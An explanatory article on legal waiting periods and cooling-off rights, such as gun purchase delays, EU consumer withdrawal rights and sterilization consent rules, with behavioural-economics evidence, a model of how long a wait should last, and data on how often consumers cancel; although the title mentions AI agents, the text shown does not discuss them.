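# Waiting periods and cooling-off rights for irreversible choices, and what they imply for AI agents

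## What are waiting periods and cooling-off rights?

In Florida, a person who buys a gun from a dealer usually has to wait three days after paying to receive it, not counting weekends and legal holidays. The Florida Statutes (2025) section *Purchase and delivery of firearms; mandatory waiting period; exceptions; penalties* sets this wait and makes it a felony for a dealer to hand the gun over early. By contrast, a shopper in France who orders a coat online can cancel the purchase and get her money back for fourteen days after the coat arrives. The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011), on consumer rights, requires every member state to give her that option.

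Both rules put time between a decision and its final effect. A waiting period is the time that the law requires between a request or consent and the act itself. It applies to everyone within its scope, so a Florida buyer who has planned the purchase for a year waits as long as one who decided that morning. A cooling-off right, also called a right of withdrawal, lets a person cancel a commitment for a set time after making it, without giving a reason. It has an effect only if the person uses it, so a shopper who regrets buying a coat must tell the seller within that time to cancel the purchase.

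The term "cooling off" is used for both. Judge Seth Aframe (2026), writing for a federal appeals court about Maine's gun law, calls the buyer's wait a "cooling off" period, while the legal scholar Peter Mankowski (2012), in *Right of Withdrawal*, uses the phrase for the time in which a consumer may cancel. Some laws also combine a waiting period with a right to cancel. Mankowski argues that a contract signed on the doorstep should have no effect until the time to cancel has run out, because protection against a rash decision is incomplete if the seller can already demand payment. For online sales, he argues that the contract must take effect at once, because otherwise the buyer would have no claim to the goods she is supposed to inspect. The European directive allows part of the protection he wants for doorstep sales. It lets member states keep older national rules that forbid the seller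 to collect payment for a set time after the contract, so the buyer has both a short waiting period before payment and a right to cancel.

Three bodies of law are the best-known examples:

- **Consumer withdrawal rights.** The European directive covers contracts that consumers make at a distance, such as online or by telephone, and contracts they make away from the trader's business premises, typically at home. In the United States, law professor Jeff Sovern told Marketplace, in *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind*, such rights attach to specific kinds of transaction and typically last three days.
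- **Publicly funded sterilization in the United States.** Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for the operation only if at least 30 and at most 180 days have passed since the patient consented, with narrow exceptions, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). A parallel rule for other federally funded programmes, which the online eCFR lists under *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older*, sets the same limits.
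- **Firearm purchase delays.** Some American states make buyers wait between paying for a gun and receiving it. Florida's wait is three days and Maine's is 72 hours.

American courts disagree about whether waiting periods for guns are lawful. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that New Mexico's seven-day wait probably violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Law Week April 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026). In April 2026, the First Circuit, another federal appeals court, found Maine's 72-hour wait "likely constitutional", in the words of the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *First Circuit Upholds 72 Hour Waiting Period Law* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear the challenge in October, as Andrews (2026) reported in *Supreme Court won't hear challenge to Maine's 72-hour waiting period*. In Florida, the state's attorney general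 sided with the groups suing to end the wait, according to Soule (2026) in *Florida's gun waiting period could end as state AG sides with challengers*, but a federal judge then blocked the repeal, according to Charles (2026) in *This State Admitted Its Gun Law Violated the Second Amendment*.

### Degrees of irreversibility

A cooling-off right works by undoing a transaction. Once the French shopper withdraws, the seller has fourteen days to refund what she paid, including standard delivery, and she has fourteen days to send the coat back, usually at her own expense. Both sides end up roughly where they started. The right is useless when the result can't be reversed. If a patient changed her mind a week after a sterilization, revoking her consent would not undo the operation.

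The gun case is less obvious, because a shop can take a gun back and refund the price. But nobody can reverse a shot that the buyer fires in the meantime, so a right to return the gun within fourteen days would not help someone in a crisis on the first evening. The delay has to come before the buyer gets the gun, even though possession is not itself the harm.

An irreversible act, then, is one whose effects people cannot undo, or can undo only at a cost near to or above the harm it did. The European rules contain examples along the whole scale:

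- **Refundable.** The shopper tries the coat on at home, as she would in a shop, and sends it back for her money.
- **Reversible at a cost.** A householder asks a decorator to start work at once and withdraws when a third of the job is done. The contract ends, but the householder owes a share of the price in proportion to the work.
- **Final.** A supplier pours heating fuel into a tank that already holds some. The new fuel has mixed inseparably with the old, and the buyer has no right to withdraw.

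Mankowski notes that some small sales fall outside the cooling-off right because reversing them would cost more than anyone could gain. He also notes that a buyer cannot give back information once she has learned it. A transaction can also become harder to reverse over time. A buyer may return a sealed film or computer program until she breaks the seal, and the decorator's client loses the right when the job is complete, provided he expressly agreed to an early start and acknowledged that completion would end the right.

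Reversing a choice can also cost one side much more than the other. If a hotel guest cancels on the day and gets a refund, the hotel may struggle to fill the room it held for them. The European Union gave this as a reason for excluding bookings for particular dates from cooling-off rights.

The directive's exceptions are an unreliable guide to what is irreversible, because some exist to stop consumers from speculating on prices at the trader's expense. Mankowski also attributes several exceptions in the earlier European laws to industry lobbying. European lawmakers responded to irreversibility by requiring consent rather than a wait. For services and digital content, the consumer must expressly consent to an early start and acknowledge that she will lose the right to cancel. That may be enough for a downloaded film, but the directive does not cover healthcare.

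### What lawmakers want the time to do

Some waiting periods are meant to let emotion subside. Maine enacted its waiting period for gun purchases about six months after a gunman killed eighteen people in Lewiston in October 2023. According to Aframe, the law was meant to reduce suicides and homicides that follow impulsive gun purchases. The hope is that the impulse will pass before the buyer has the gun. Whether it does depends partly on how well people can foresee their later wishes when emotions are high, and on how long the wait lasts.

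Waiting periods and cooling-off rights can help people escape pressure to agree. Someone who signs a contract at her kitchen table has the seller in front of her. In the directive's opening statement of reasons, the European Union justifies the right to withdraw from such contracts by the risk of surprise and psychological pressure. Member states may extend the fourteen days to thirty if the trader came uninvited. Officials can also apply pressure. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires whoever obtains consent to a publicly funded sterilization to certify that they told the patient she would lose no federal benefits by refusing. A month's delay gives her time away from the person who asked.

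A waiting period can give people time to gather information. An online shopper cannot examine the goods before she buys, so her fourteen-day cooling-off period begins when they arrive, not when she orders. Sovern told Marketplace that door-to-door salesmen usually offered one product, and customers needed a few days to find out what competitors charged. Under the sterilization rules, a patient must be told about the procedure, its risks, its benefits and the 30-day wait as part of giving consent, according to the eCFR. The wait does not provide these facts, but it may give her time to absorb them or ask someone else about them.

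A waiting period can also give other people time to check or step in. Florida's wait for gun purchases lasts three days or until the state finishes its records check on the buyer, whichever is later. During a longer delay, a relative, a doctor or the police might also learn of the buyer's plan and intervene, although the buyer has no duty to tell them.

One law can serve several of these purposes, but the arguments for one purpose do not carry over to another. Florida's three-day wait, which the Mountain States Legal Foundation is challenging in court, is an example. In its *First Amended Complaint* (2025), the Foundation points out that a buyer whose records check comes back clean instantly must still wait the full three days, and it takes this as a sign that the delay is arbitrary. A more modest conclusion is that the records check can justify only the time it takes, and that the remaining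 days must be justified by evidence about impulsive buyers.

Evidence that a waiting period saves lives would have to show fewer deaths overall, not just fewer deaths from the purchases it delays. If people turn to another method or another seller, which researchers call substitution, the delay has not prevented the harm. A wait for a records check should be judged by how often the check finds a buyer who may not lawfully own a gun, and how long that takes. A wait meant to inform people should be judged by whether they learn anything during it and choose differently as a result.

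Protecting customers from pressure is the hardest purpose to test by counting cancellations, at least for cooling-off rights. If few customers cancel, the right may be useless, or sellers may have stopped pressuring them because they know customers can cancel. Mankowski argues that the right's existence alone disciplines honest traders, though not fraudulent ones.

The Lewiston shooting is a poor example of what a waiting period is meant to prevent. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Amendment Roundup* (2026), a commentary on a blog written mostly by law professors, notes that the killer bought the gun on 6 July and used it in the attack on 25 October. A 72-hour wait would have ended more than three months before the shooting. This is a good objection to presenting the law as a remedy for that massacre, but it has much less force against the purpose Aframe describes, which is to prevent suicides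 and homicides soon after a purchase. Assessing the law's effect on those requires looking at deaths across many purchases.

### The two errors

Every delay trades off two errors. It can let a mistaken act through, as when a buyer's crisis outlasts the three days or a shopper misses the deadline to return something she regrets. It can also delay or prevent a sound act. The Volokh Conspiracy criticizes Maine's law for this second error, arguing that a person under immediate threat may need a gun today and that the quoted passage of the statute makes no allowance for her. The appeals court gave weight to a statement from the Maine Coalition to End Domestic Violence, which warned that a gun was more likely to be used against such a person than to protect her, and which offered services to keep her safe during the wait. The two sides disagree about whether her purchase would be sound or dangerous,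 and that must be decided before anyone can count the law's errors.

Rules meant to delay a choice can also prevent it. Consent to a publicly funded sterilization expires after 180 days, and the *Final Federal Sterilization Consent Recommendations* (2023) warn that for many people this happens before they can get the operation. The document proposes extending the limit to 365 days rather than abolishing it, because people's plans change and an expiry date can prompt fresh counselling. What happens when the time runs out is a separate design choice. A patient who hasn't had the operation by then loses her consent, whereas a Florida gun buyer can collect the gun.

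The two forms of delay also affect different people. A cooling-off right helps only buyers who notice their mistake and act on it in time, and it doesn't affect sound purchases unless sellers raise prices to cover returns. A waiting period can also help buyers who would not notice or act in time, but it makes everyone wait. If one purchase in a hundred would be a mistake, the other ninety-nine buyers wait without benefiting. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the delay prevents the mistaken purchase, how much harm that purchase would have done, and how much the wait burdens each of the other buyers. These factors are very different for a coat, a gun and a sterilization.

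Lawmakers can reduce the burden of a waiting period by exempting people whom a delay is unlikely to help. Florida exempts holders of a concealed-weapon licence and buyers who trade in another firearm from its waiting period for gun purchases. Most of them presumably have a gun already, so making them wait for another would do little to keep them from acting on an impulse.

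## Why would a delay change a decision, and how long should it be?

A delay can help only if something changes in the meantime, either the person's mood and thinking or the facts available to her. Economists have studied both kinds of change and have a formal account of how a passing mood can lead someone to make a choice she later regrets.

### Projection bias

In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) argue that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how much. They call this projection bias. For example, a hungry shopper knows that she will be less hungry after dinner but still buys too much food.

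To state this exactly, let u(c, s) be the satisfaction, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c when she is in state s. The state stands for whatever affects her tastes, such as hunger, mood or habit. If she is in state s′ now, she predicts her utility in a future state s to be

(1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′),

where α lies between 0 and 1. With α at 0 she predicts correctly, and with α at 1 she expects to feel exactly as she does now.

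An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Loewenstein and colleagues cite, illustrates the cases in between. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. They allowed for how hungry they would be then, but their hunger when choosing still swayed them. Among workers due to receive the snack just after lunch, when they would be full, 26% of those who were full when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 42% of those who were hungry. Among workers due to receive it late in the afternoon, when they would be hungry, the figures were 56% and 78%.

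The state can also change within minutes. In another study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people in treatment for heroin addiction chose between cash and an extra dose of a substitute drug, which they would receive at a visit five days later. Those who chose just before taking that day's dose valued the extra dose almost twice as much as those who chose just after.

Suppose a product costs P and lasts D days, and the buyer values a day's use at μ̄ on average but at μ₁ on the day she is in the shop. Its true value to her is Dμ̄ − P. Under the formula, she perceives it as Dμ̄ + αD(μ₁ − μ̄) − P, so her mood in the shop affects her estimate for every day she will own the product.

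Suppose a buyer is considering a gym membership that costs €250 and lasts 100 days. On an average day she would value a day's membership at €2, so the whole membership is worth €200 to her and she would lose €50 by joining. But she visits on a day when she is keen to get fit and values a day's membership at €4. If α is 0.5, she expects to value it at €3 a day from then on, so the membership seems worth €300 and she joins.

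The same bias can put her off a good purchase if she visits on a day when she feels lazy. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the two errors don't cancel out, because someone who wrongly declines can come back tomorrow but someone who wrongly buys can't undo the purchase. If the gym is open every day, she will join on the first day that she values membership at €3 or more, even though she should never join.

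Now suppose that the gym must wait and ask her to confirm on a later day, so she has to be keen twice. If she is that keen on one day in ten, and her mood each day is independent of her mood on other days, nine in ten of her applications will fail at the second step. But she can apply again, and on average it will take ten applications for one to go through. The delay makes each application much less likely to end in a mistake, but it may only postpone the mistake for someone who keeps applying.

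Whether a delay changes a decision also depends on how long moods last. If her enthusiasm lasts a month, a three-day wait changes nothing. But some feelings change quickly. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study of 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care whose will to live, on a 100-point scale, varied by an average of 30 percent over twelve hours and by more than 60 percent over thirty days. The case for delaying gun purchases depends largely on whether suicidal crises pass as quickly.

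Mood can also affect a second decision made on another day. A buyer who reconsiders on an unusually gloomy day may drop a purchase that would have served her well. Delay improves decisions on average only if people tend to make their requests in an unusual state. Sellers have good reason to create such a state. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that music, enticing displays and pressure to decide on the spot may exploit projection bias. They expect cooling-off rights to weaken the incentive to use such tactics, because a seller who stirs up enthusiasm may have to pay for the returns.

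Their theory also gives a reason to doubt such rights. People value things more once they own them, and they fail to predict this. In one experiment, people who had a coffee mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, while people without one would pay $1.85.

The people without mugs guessed that owners would ask $4.39, so they predicted the direction of the change but underestimated its size. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that people may overestimate, when they buy, how easily they will return the goods. A wait before delivery avoids this problem because the buyer reconsiders before she has grown attached to the goods.

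### Present bias

A person may know exactly how she will feel next month and still regret a choice because she gave too much weight to today. Economists call this present bias. In the usual model, she counts immediate costs and benefits in full and multiplies all later ones by a factor β, which is less than 1. Reddinger (2025) gives the example of a worker who decides in advance how to split a workload between two weeks, and then wants to do less of it once the first workday arrives.

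Suppose a lender offers €100 now for €130 in a month, and β is 0.7. The borrower counts the repayment as €91, so she takes the loan. If she must make a binding choice three days before the cash arrives, both sums lie in the future, so she counts them as €70 and €91 and declines. But if she can choose again on the third day, the cash is immediate and she borrows.

So a wait before the choice does nothing to counter present bias, as *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2016) derives formally. A gap between a binding choice and its payoff does help. Projection bias needs the opposite remedy, a chance to decide again in a different state, because delivering the goods later doesn't correct a binding choice made in a passing mood. A law that delays delivery and lets the buyer cancel in the meantime helps with both biases, since she has to want the purchase both well before delivery and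 on the day it arrives.

It is often hard to tell which bias caused a decision. Della Vigna and Malmendier found that gym members in New England on a flat monthly fee paid $17 per visit, although they could have paid $10 per visit without a membership. They attributed this to members overestimating their future self-control. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the members may also have expected to stay as enthusiastic as they were on the day they joined. They think this projection bias matters more for durable goods, whose benefits mostly come later, and present bias matters more for things like potato chips.

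### Evidence from purchases

Returned goods are a rare direct sign of regret. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied catalogue orders of cold-weather items. If buyers project today's weather onto the rest of the winter, they should order more things they don't need on very cold days and later return them. The estimates fit this prediction: when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, the probability of a return rose by 3.95 percent. That is a small effect for a large drop in temperature, but weather is a milder influence than a door-to-door salesman, and people may keep things they regret buying because returning them is a hassle.

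Other purchases follow the weather too, but the reason is less clear. *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor Movie Tickets* reports that customers buying advance tickets for an open-air cinema responded strongly to the weather at the time of purchase, even though it had no bearing on the evening they would attend. Projection bias could explain this, but so could salience, since sunshine draws attention to the pleasures of sitting outside. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* reports that sales of air conditioners were higher on hot days, when buyers also searched less before choosing and tended to buy less efficient models. The study favours memory and attention as the explanation.

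The difference may not matter much for the design of a waiting period. Under either explanation, a buyer who hastily chose an air conditioner because of the heat could benefit from reconsidering on a cooler day. But none of these studies imposed a delay, so they support only the first half of the argument, that people's circumstances when they decide affect what they choose.

### Experiments that impose a wait

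In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject small offers, apparently out of anger at the unfairness.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students at Maastricht University play for €10. Half of the responders answered an offer at once. The others saw the offer, filled in a questionnaire and then answered, after an average of 10 minutes and 14 seconds. With the delay, acceptance rose from 0% to 66% for offers of €1 and from 16% to 75% for offers of €2. The delay made no significant difference to acceptance of higher offers, and it didn't matter whether the questionnaire asked about favourite colours, reasoning puzzles or social justice.

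These effects are very large for a ten-minute delay, but they are based on few decisions, since each condition had 42 responders and only some of them received a low offer.

Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran a much larger experiment over the internet, with 1,250 participants and a 24-hour wait. The proposer could split ten units evenly or keep eight. Responders learned after answering that they could revise their decision the next day. Some participants played for cash, at one euro per unit, and others for lottery tickets with the same expected value and a chance of winning €500.

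Among responders who played for lottery tickets and got the unfair offer, the rejection rate fell from 27.68% to 20.54% after cooling off. Among those who played for cash, it fell from 42.55% to 39.36%, which Oechssler and colleagues do not consider a noticeable drop. They conclude that cooling off works when the stakes seem high.

That conclusion needs some caution because the contrast between high and low stakes depends on a handful of people. Eleven of the lottery players switched from rejecting to accepting, and three switched the other way. Among the cash players, nine switched to accepting and six to rejecting. The reported probability of getting the lottery result by chance, 0.029, comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the fourteen lottery players who switched gives about 0.057.

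Ten minutes may have had much more effect than a day because Grimm and Mengel's responders had not yet given an answer when the wait began, whereas those who waited a day had to change one. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to do this. If so, waiting-period laws may have little effect, because a gun buyer has already paid and a patient has already consented when the wait starts. They are more like the responders whose answers barely changed.

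The changed decisions also may not have been better. Accepting €1 leaves a player €1 richer, but a player who cares about fairness may have meant it when she refused. Grimm and Mengel ask which of the two decisions reveals what people really want. The experiment shows that a delay can change a choice, but showing that the delay corrects a mistake would require another measure, such as later regret.

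Imas and colleagues used a task where the better choice is easier to identify. They recruited 122 people online to count the zeros in large tables of digits, a dull job, over two one-hour work periods. Participants could do 40 tables in the first hour or put some off until the second, which usually meant doing more in total. At the highest rate, someone who put off all 40 had to do 60. The experiment lasted equally long either way, and participants could spend any leftover time as they liked.

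One group chose as soon as they saw the terms, and another waited an hour after seeing them before choosing. Those who waited assigned 17% more tables to the first work period. They put all the work there in 73% of their choices, compared with 46% for the group that chose immediately.

Two more groups help explain why. One waited an hour before seeing the terms and chose much like people who had not waited, presumably because they had no choice to think about during that hour. The other made a binding choice about work that would start an hour later. If waiting helped only by making people stick to a plan despite present bias, this group should have assigned at least as many tables to the first period as people who waited after seeing the terms. Instead, they assigned only about one more than people who chose at once, while those who waited assigned five more.

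The effect appeared again, with an increase of 14%, in a laboratory where 72 participants could not use phones or talk to each other. Both groups then answered trick questions they had not seen before and scored about the same, averaging 2.00 out of 3 with the wait and 1.97 without it. Imas and colleagues infer that the wait led people to think through the particular choice but did not make them more reflective in general. This mechanism is different from a fading mood, and it works only if the person knows the terms before the wait begins.

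In their third experiment, 258 customers at a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, each received a coupon for flour that rose in value by a bag a day, from one bag to five. When customers could use the coupon at once, 25% took the single bag. When they had to wait a day before the first redemption date, 9% took it.

The shop result is weaker than it looks. Customers who could redeem at once were already in the shop, and some may have done so to save a trip or because they doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later. Among customers who held out beyond the first date, those with the waiting period also redeemed 0.73 days sooner than those without it. Imas and colleagues attribute this to selection, since anyone who resists an immediate bag of flour is likely to be patient. But the two results together imply that customers who had to wait ended up with no more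 flour on average than those who did not, and selection cannot explain that.

Other experiments found no effect. Imas and colleagues cite work by Andersen and others in which time for reflection did not change how people behaved in games testing generosity and honesty.

### Waiting for information

A delay can be valuable even to someone with no biases, if she will learn something before she takes a step she can't undo. Suppose a landowner wants to fell an old wood for timber. Felling it has a 60% chance of leaving her €100,000 better off and a 40% chance of leaving her €120,000 worse off, because a protected species may live there. Felling the wood today has an expected value of €12,000, so it seems worth doing.

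But suppose a survey next week will show whether the species is there. If she waits, she can fell the wood only if the species is absent, and the expected value rises to €60,000. Waiting is worth €48,000 to her, minus the cost of a week's delay. Economists call this gain an option value because it comes from keeping an option open.

If there is no survey, she will face the same choice next week with the same odds, so she gains nothing by waiting and may lose something. Waiting for information that is too weak to change her mind doesn't help either. Felling is worthwhile as long as the chance of a good outcome is above about 55%, so if a survey could only move that chance from 60% to 58% or 62%, she would fell whatever it found.

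Waiting is also worth less when she can reverse the act. If she could undo the felling for €10,000 after discovering a problem, she could start today and expect €56,000. Waiting for the survey would add only €4,000. This is why a right to cancel afterwards can be enough protection for someone buying a coat, but not for someone being sterilized.

A delay can change a decision even when it brings no new facts. The laboratory participants who waited an hour before dividing up their work learned none, yet they chose differently, perhaps because they had formed a better idea of what each option would be like.

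### How long should a wait last?

A simple model brings these considerations together. It is an illustration and not a finding from the literature. Suppose that a share p of requests are mistakes, and that each mistake costs L if it goes ahead. People recognize their mistakes at a constant rate λ per day and withdraw the request when they do, so that after T days a fraction e^(−λT) of the mistakes remains. Each day of waiting costs c per request, sound or mistaken. The net benefit per request is then

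pL(1 − e^(−λT)) − cT.

An extra day is worth adding as long as it prevents more harm than it costs. The harm that it prevents is about pLλe^(−λT), which shrinks as T grows because fewer mistakes are left to catch. Setting this equal to c gives the best length:

T* = (1/λ) ln(pLλ/c).

If pLλ is no greater than c, even the start of the wait costs more than it saves, and the best length is zero.

Suppose that 2% of requests are mistakes, each mistake costs €10,000, λ is 0.5 a day and each day of waiting costs €10. The best wait is then about 4.6 days. If only 0.1% of requests are mistakes, the best wait is zero. Both results can hold for the same act when some groups make the mistake more often than others, which supports exempting the groups who rarely make it.

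With 2% mistakes, different lengths compare as follows:

| Wait in days | Share of mistakes that people recognize in time | Net benefit per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | €69 |
| 3 | 78% | €125 |
| 4.6 | 90% | €134 |
| 7 | 97% | €124 |
| 14 | 99.9% | €60 |
| 30 | almost 100% | −€100 |

Waits of three days and seven days work almost equally well, so lawmakers do not need to find the exact optimum. But a month is worse than no wait at all, because the burden of waiting keeps growing long after people have caught nearly every mistake.

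When people recognize their mistakes more slowly, the best wait gets longer only up to a point, because each day of waiting also achieves less. For given values of p, L and c, the best wait is never longer than pL/(ec), where e is about 2.72. In the example, that limit is 7.4 days, whatever the value of λ. A 30-day wait can be best only if the expected harm per request, pL, is at least 82 times the cost of a day's delay.

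λ is the hardest number to estimate. In the lottery version of the negotiation experiment, 11 of 31 rejections turned into acceptances within a day. If we treat every rejection as a mistake, λ is about 0.44 a day. The same calculation for Grimm and Mengel's €1 offers gives about 150 a day. With the other numbers unchanged, the best wait is about five days on the first estimate and an hour and a quarter on the second. None of these experiments was designed to compare waits of different lengths, and Imas and colleagues say they cannot tell how long a wait needs to be to work.

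The model also leaves out several things that can matter more than whether the wait is three days or seven. For example, it assumes that people eventually recognize every mistake, but some regrets arise only years later, when circumstances have changed, and any practical waiting period will end before they appear.

A delay prevents less harm, but is no less of a burden, when people reach the same end by another route during the wait. If half of the people who would have dropped a mistaken request do this, the delay can prevent only half as much harm, and the best wait drops from 4.6 days to 3.2. If nine in ten do, the best wait is zero.

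Missed deadlines add a cost that does not grow steadily with each day of waiting. Suppose a wait causes one in a hundred sound requests to lapse, as can happen when a patient's consent expires, and each lapsed request was worth €5,000 to the person who made it. The expected loss is about €49 per request, which cancels more than a third of the €134 gain.

Finally, c is an average, so it is €10 a day whether everyone loses €10 a day or ninety-nine people lose €1 and one loses €901. The formula gives a delay of 4.6 days in both cases, but in the second, one person loses more than €4,000 and the others lose less than €5 each.

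## Do consumers use their right to withdraw?

A cooling-off right protects a buyer only if she cancels, or if the seller behaves better because she might. American sellers say very few customers cancel. Australian consumers say they cancel more often, though part of the difference arises because the surveys counted different things.

### The rules

In 1964, Britain gave people who bought goods on instalments a right to cancel. Michigan passed a cooling-off law a year later, and other states soon followed (Sovern 2014, *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*). The US Federal Trade Commission then adopted a rule, which took effect in 1974, for sales made in people's homes and at certain other places away from the seller's shop. The seller must tell the buyer in writing that she has three business days to cancel.

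Lawmakers seem to have chosen three days largely on intuition. Some witnesses at the Commission's hearings asked for five days or a week, but nobody had evidence of what difference a longer period would make.

Congress had already created a similar right for borrowers in the Truth in Lending Act of 1968. The right applies to many loans secured by the borrower's main home, but not to mortgages for buying or building it. The borrower can cancel until midnight on the third business day after she makes the deal or receives the required information, whichever is later. If she cancels, the lender loses its claim on the home and must refund what she paid, and she must return what she received. In many states a contractor who works on a house automatically gets a claim on it, so the right also covers many home improvements.

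The House of Representatives had first voted to make lenders give borrowers the information three days before the deal, which was closer to a waiting period. Negotiators from the two chambers replaced this with a right to cancel afterwards, and they gave no reason for the change in their report.

The European right lasts much longer. Consumers have 14 calendar days to withdraw from purchases made online or by telephone, and from purchases of €50 or more made from a doorstep seller, from a street trader or at a sales party, according to *Cooling-Off Period*, a guide from the network of European Consumer Centres (ECC-Net). For a service, the period starts when the consumer makes the contract. Buyers of goods can usually also cancel before delivery. If the last day is not a working day, the period runs to the end of the next working day.

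A consumer has to tell the trader that she is withdrawing, because sending the goods back isn't enough. The trader must supply a standard form, but she can write a letter or an email instead. The trader must pay the return postage unless she was warned before ordering that she would have to pay it. The trader can hold back the refund until the goods arrive or she proves that she has sent them. If the trader doesn't inform her of the right at all, she has longer to use it.

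The right doesn't cover a tailor-made suit, a purchase from a private individual or an urgent visit from a plumber. It doesn't cover purchases in a shop either, although many shops accept returns voluntarily.

Consumer Affairs Victoria, the Australian state's consumer agency, reviewed the state's separate rules for different kinds of contract in *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009). It also commissioned a survey that asked recent buyers whether they had known when they bought that they could withdraw.

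| Purchase | Time to cancel | What the seller could keep | Buyers who knew of the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home not bought at auction | 3 business days | A$100 or 0.2% of the price, whichever was greater | 81% |
| Building work | 5 business days | A$100 plus expenses | 73% |
| Doorstep sale | 10 days | Nothing, unless the buyer damaged the goods | 63% |
| Used car from a dealer | 3 business days | A$100 or 1% of the price, whichever was greater | 61% |
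| Telephone sale | 10 days | Nothing, unless the buyer damaged the goods | 57% |

Consumer Affairs Victoria could find no clear rationale for many of the differences in the length of cooling-off periods. More worryingly, the last column shows that buyers were more likely to know their rights when they bought a house, which usually involves lawyers and documents, than when a stranger telephoned to sell them something. If doorstep or telephone sellers failed to give the required notice, their customers had six months to cancel, which was a heavy penalty for the seller.

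### How often people cancel

In 2010, Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses that they thought had to offer a cooling-off right. Only 200 (10.7%) answered questions, and 155 of those said they gave customers the written notice. Most were home improvement contractors and the rest were gyms. Among the 155, 35% said customers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% put the figure at 10% or more.

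These are shares of sellers, not of buyers, and many of the sellers may have been small. If 1% of all customers cancel, a contractor who has had only 50 customers has about a 60% chance of never having seen a cancellation. A small share of buyers may therefore cancel even though many sellers answered "never." Sovern also points out that the businesses willing to answer were probably more conscientious than the rest. Fourteen of the 200 volunteered that other firms used high-pressure tactics or that customers had complained of them.

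Two surveys that the Federal Trade Commission sponsored in 1981 also found that consumers rarely used the right. One questioned more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had bought something at home, at work or at a sales party in the previous year. None had used the rule to cancel. In the other, 100 executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days. However, about a third of them did not know their company's figure or left cancellations to distributors.

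Cancellation rates varied widely around that average. Among the 47 executives who reported cancelled contracts at their company, the mean rate was 6%, but four put it at 20%, two at 25% and one at 28%. A few firms can therefore have many cancellations even when the national average is near zero, and legislators may have written the rule with those firms in mind.

For the Victorian survey, interviewers telephoned 1,500 people in 2008. They chose 600 at random and selected the rest to include enough people who had bought something covered by the law or had cancelled such a purchase. After weighting the answers to represent the state, Consumer Affairs Victoria estimated that 8% of Victorians had used a cooling-off right in the previous two years. About 43% had either bought something covered or cancelled such a purchase, so nearly one in five of the people who could have used the right did so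 at least once.

This is far higher than the American figures, but it counts people over two years rather than contracts. If each person signed three covered contracts in that time and was equally likely to cancel any of them, the rate would be about 7% per contract, or 4% with five contracts each. Victoria's cooling-off periods for doorstep and telephone sales were also longer, and more than half of the buyers had signed up for gas or electricity, which a household can cancel without returning anything.

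Some of the 8% may not have used a legal right. In longer interviews, many consumers confused cooling-off periods with warranties, trial periods and money-back guarantees. Before Victoria had a cooling-off right for new cars, 63% of the people surveyed thought it already had one.

Ordinary returns are more common than the cancellations that American sellers report. Returns to American retailers came to 8.77% of sales in 2012, according to trade figures that Sovern cites, and an estimate for online shops was about 7%. Those figures include unwanted gifts and some fraud, but most of the returns came from people who had received the product and found that they didn't like it. A householder who signs a contract for a new roof has no product to try. High return rates for online clothes would show that shoppers value the chance to inspect goods, but they would be little evidence of whether people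 who give in to a salesman at home later manage to cancel.

### Why so few cancel

The simplest explanation is that most buyers are satisfied. In the 1981 consumer survey, 78% were very satisfied with their purchase, and only seven people reported being dissatisfied before the product arrived.

But they had little chance to discover a problem in time, since 82% received the product only after the three days were over. Sellers often hold back delivery because they don't want to recover goods from someone who cancels. Buyers then can't inspect the product while they can still cancel, and the right to cancel becomes something like a waiting period, even for buyers who are sure of their choice. Traders in Victoria told Consumer Affairs Victoria that customers resented the delay without realizing the reason for it.

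Ignorance of the right also affects how often consumers use it. When they made the purchase, a third of Victorian buyers did not know that they could cancel. Sovern found more cancellations among sellers who told customers about the right as well as giving them the written notice. Of the sellers who gave only the notice, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told customers. One seller who did not mention the right said that doing so might "induce a cancellation".

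Sovern concludes that the law should require sellers to tell customers about the right in person. The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because sellers chose whether to mention the right aloud. One described mentioning it to hesitant customers, who are more likely to cancel anyway. Sovern's coding of vague answers also widened part of the gap. Eleven sellers, all of whom mentioned the right aloud, said that "few" customers cancelled, or something similar, and he counted them as having cancellation rates of 1% to 5%. On his count, 43% of the sellers who mentioned the right aloud had a rate of at least 1%, against 20% of those who did not. Counting the eleven as below 1% would reduce the 43% to about a third. How the eleven are counted doesn't affect the difference between the two groups in the share of sellers who never saw a cancellation.

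Even people who know about the right may not use it. In Victoria, 29% of consumers thought it was too hard to cancel a contract and 25% felt uncomfortable about doing so. Sellers can add to the difficulty. One introduction agency, a business that finds partners for single people, said that about three clients a month changed their minds, but only one in three cancelled after the agency had talked to them. Another, which charged a joining fee of A$1,000, had clients who looked doubtful sign a request to start work immediately, which got round the limit on how much it could keep.

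Used-car dealers in Victoria could ask buyers to waive their right to withdraw, and some did so in 30% to 40% of sales. Buyers usually learned of the waiver when they came to collect the car, and they signed because they wanted to drive it home.

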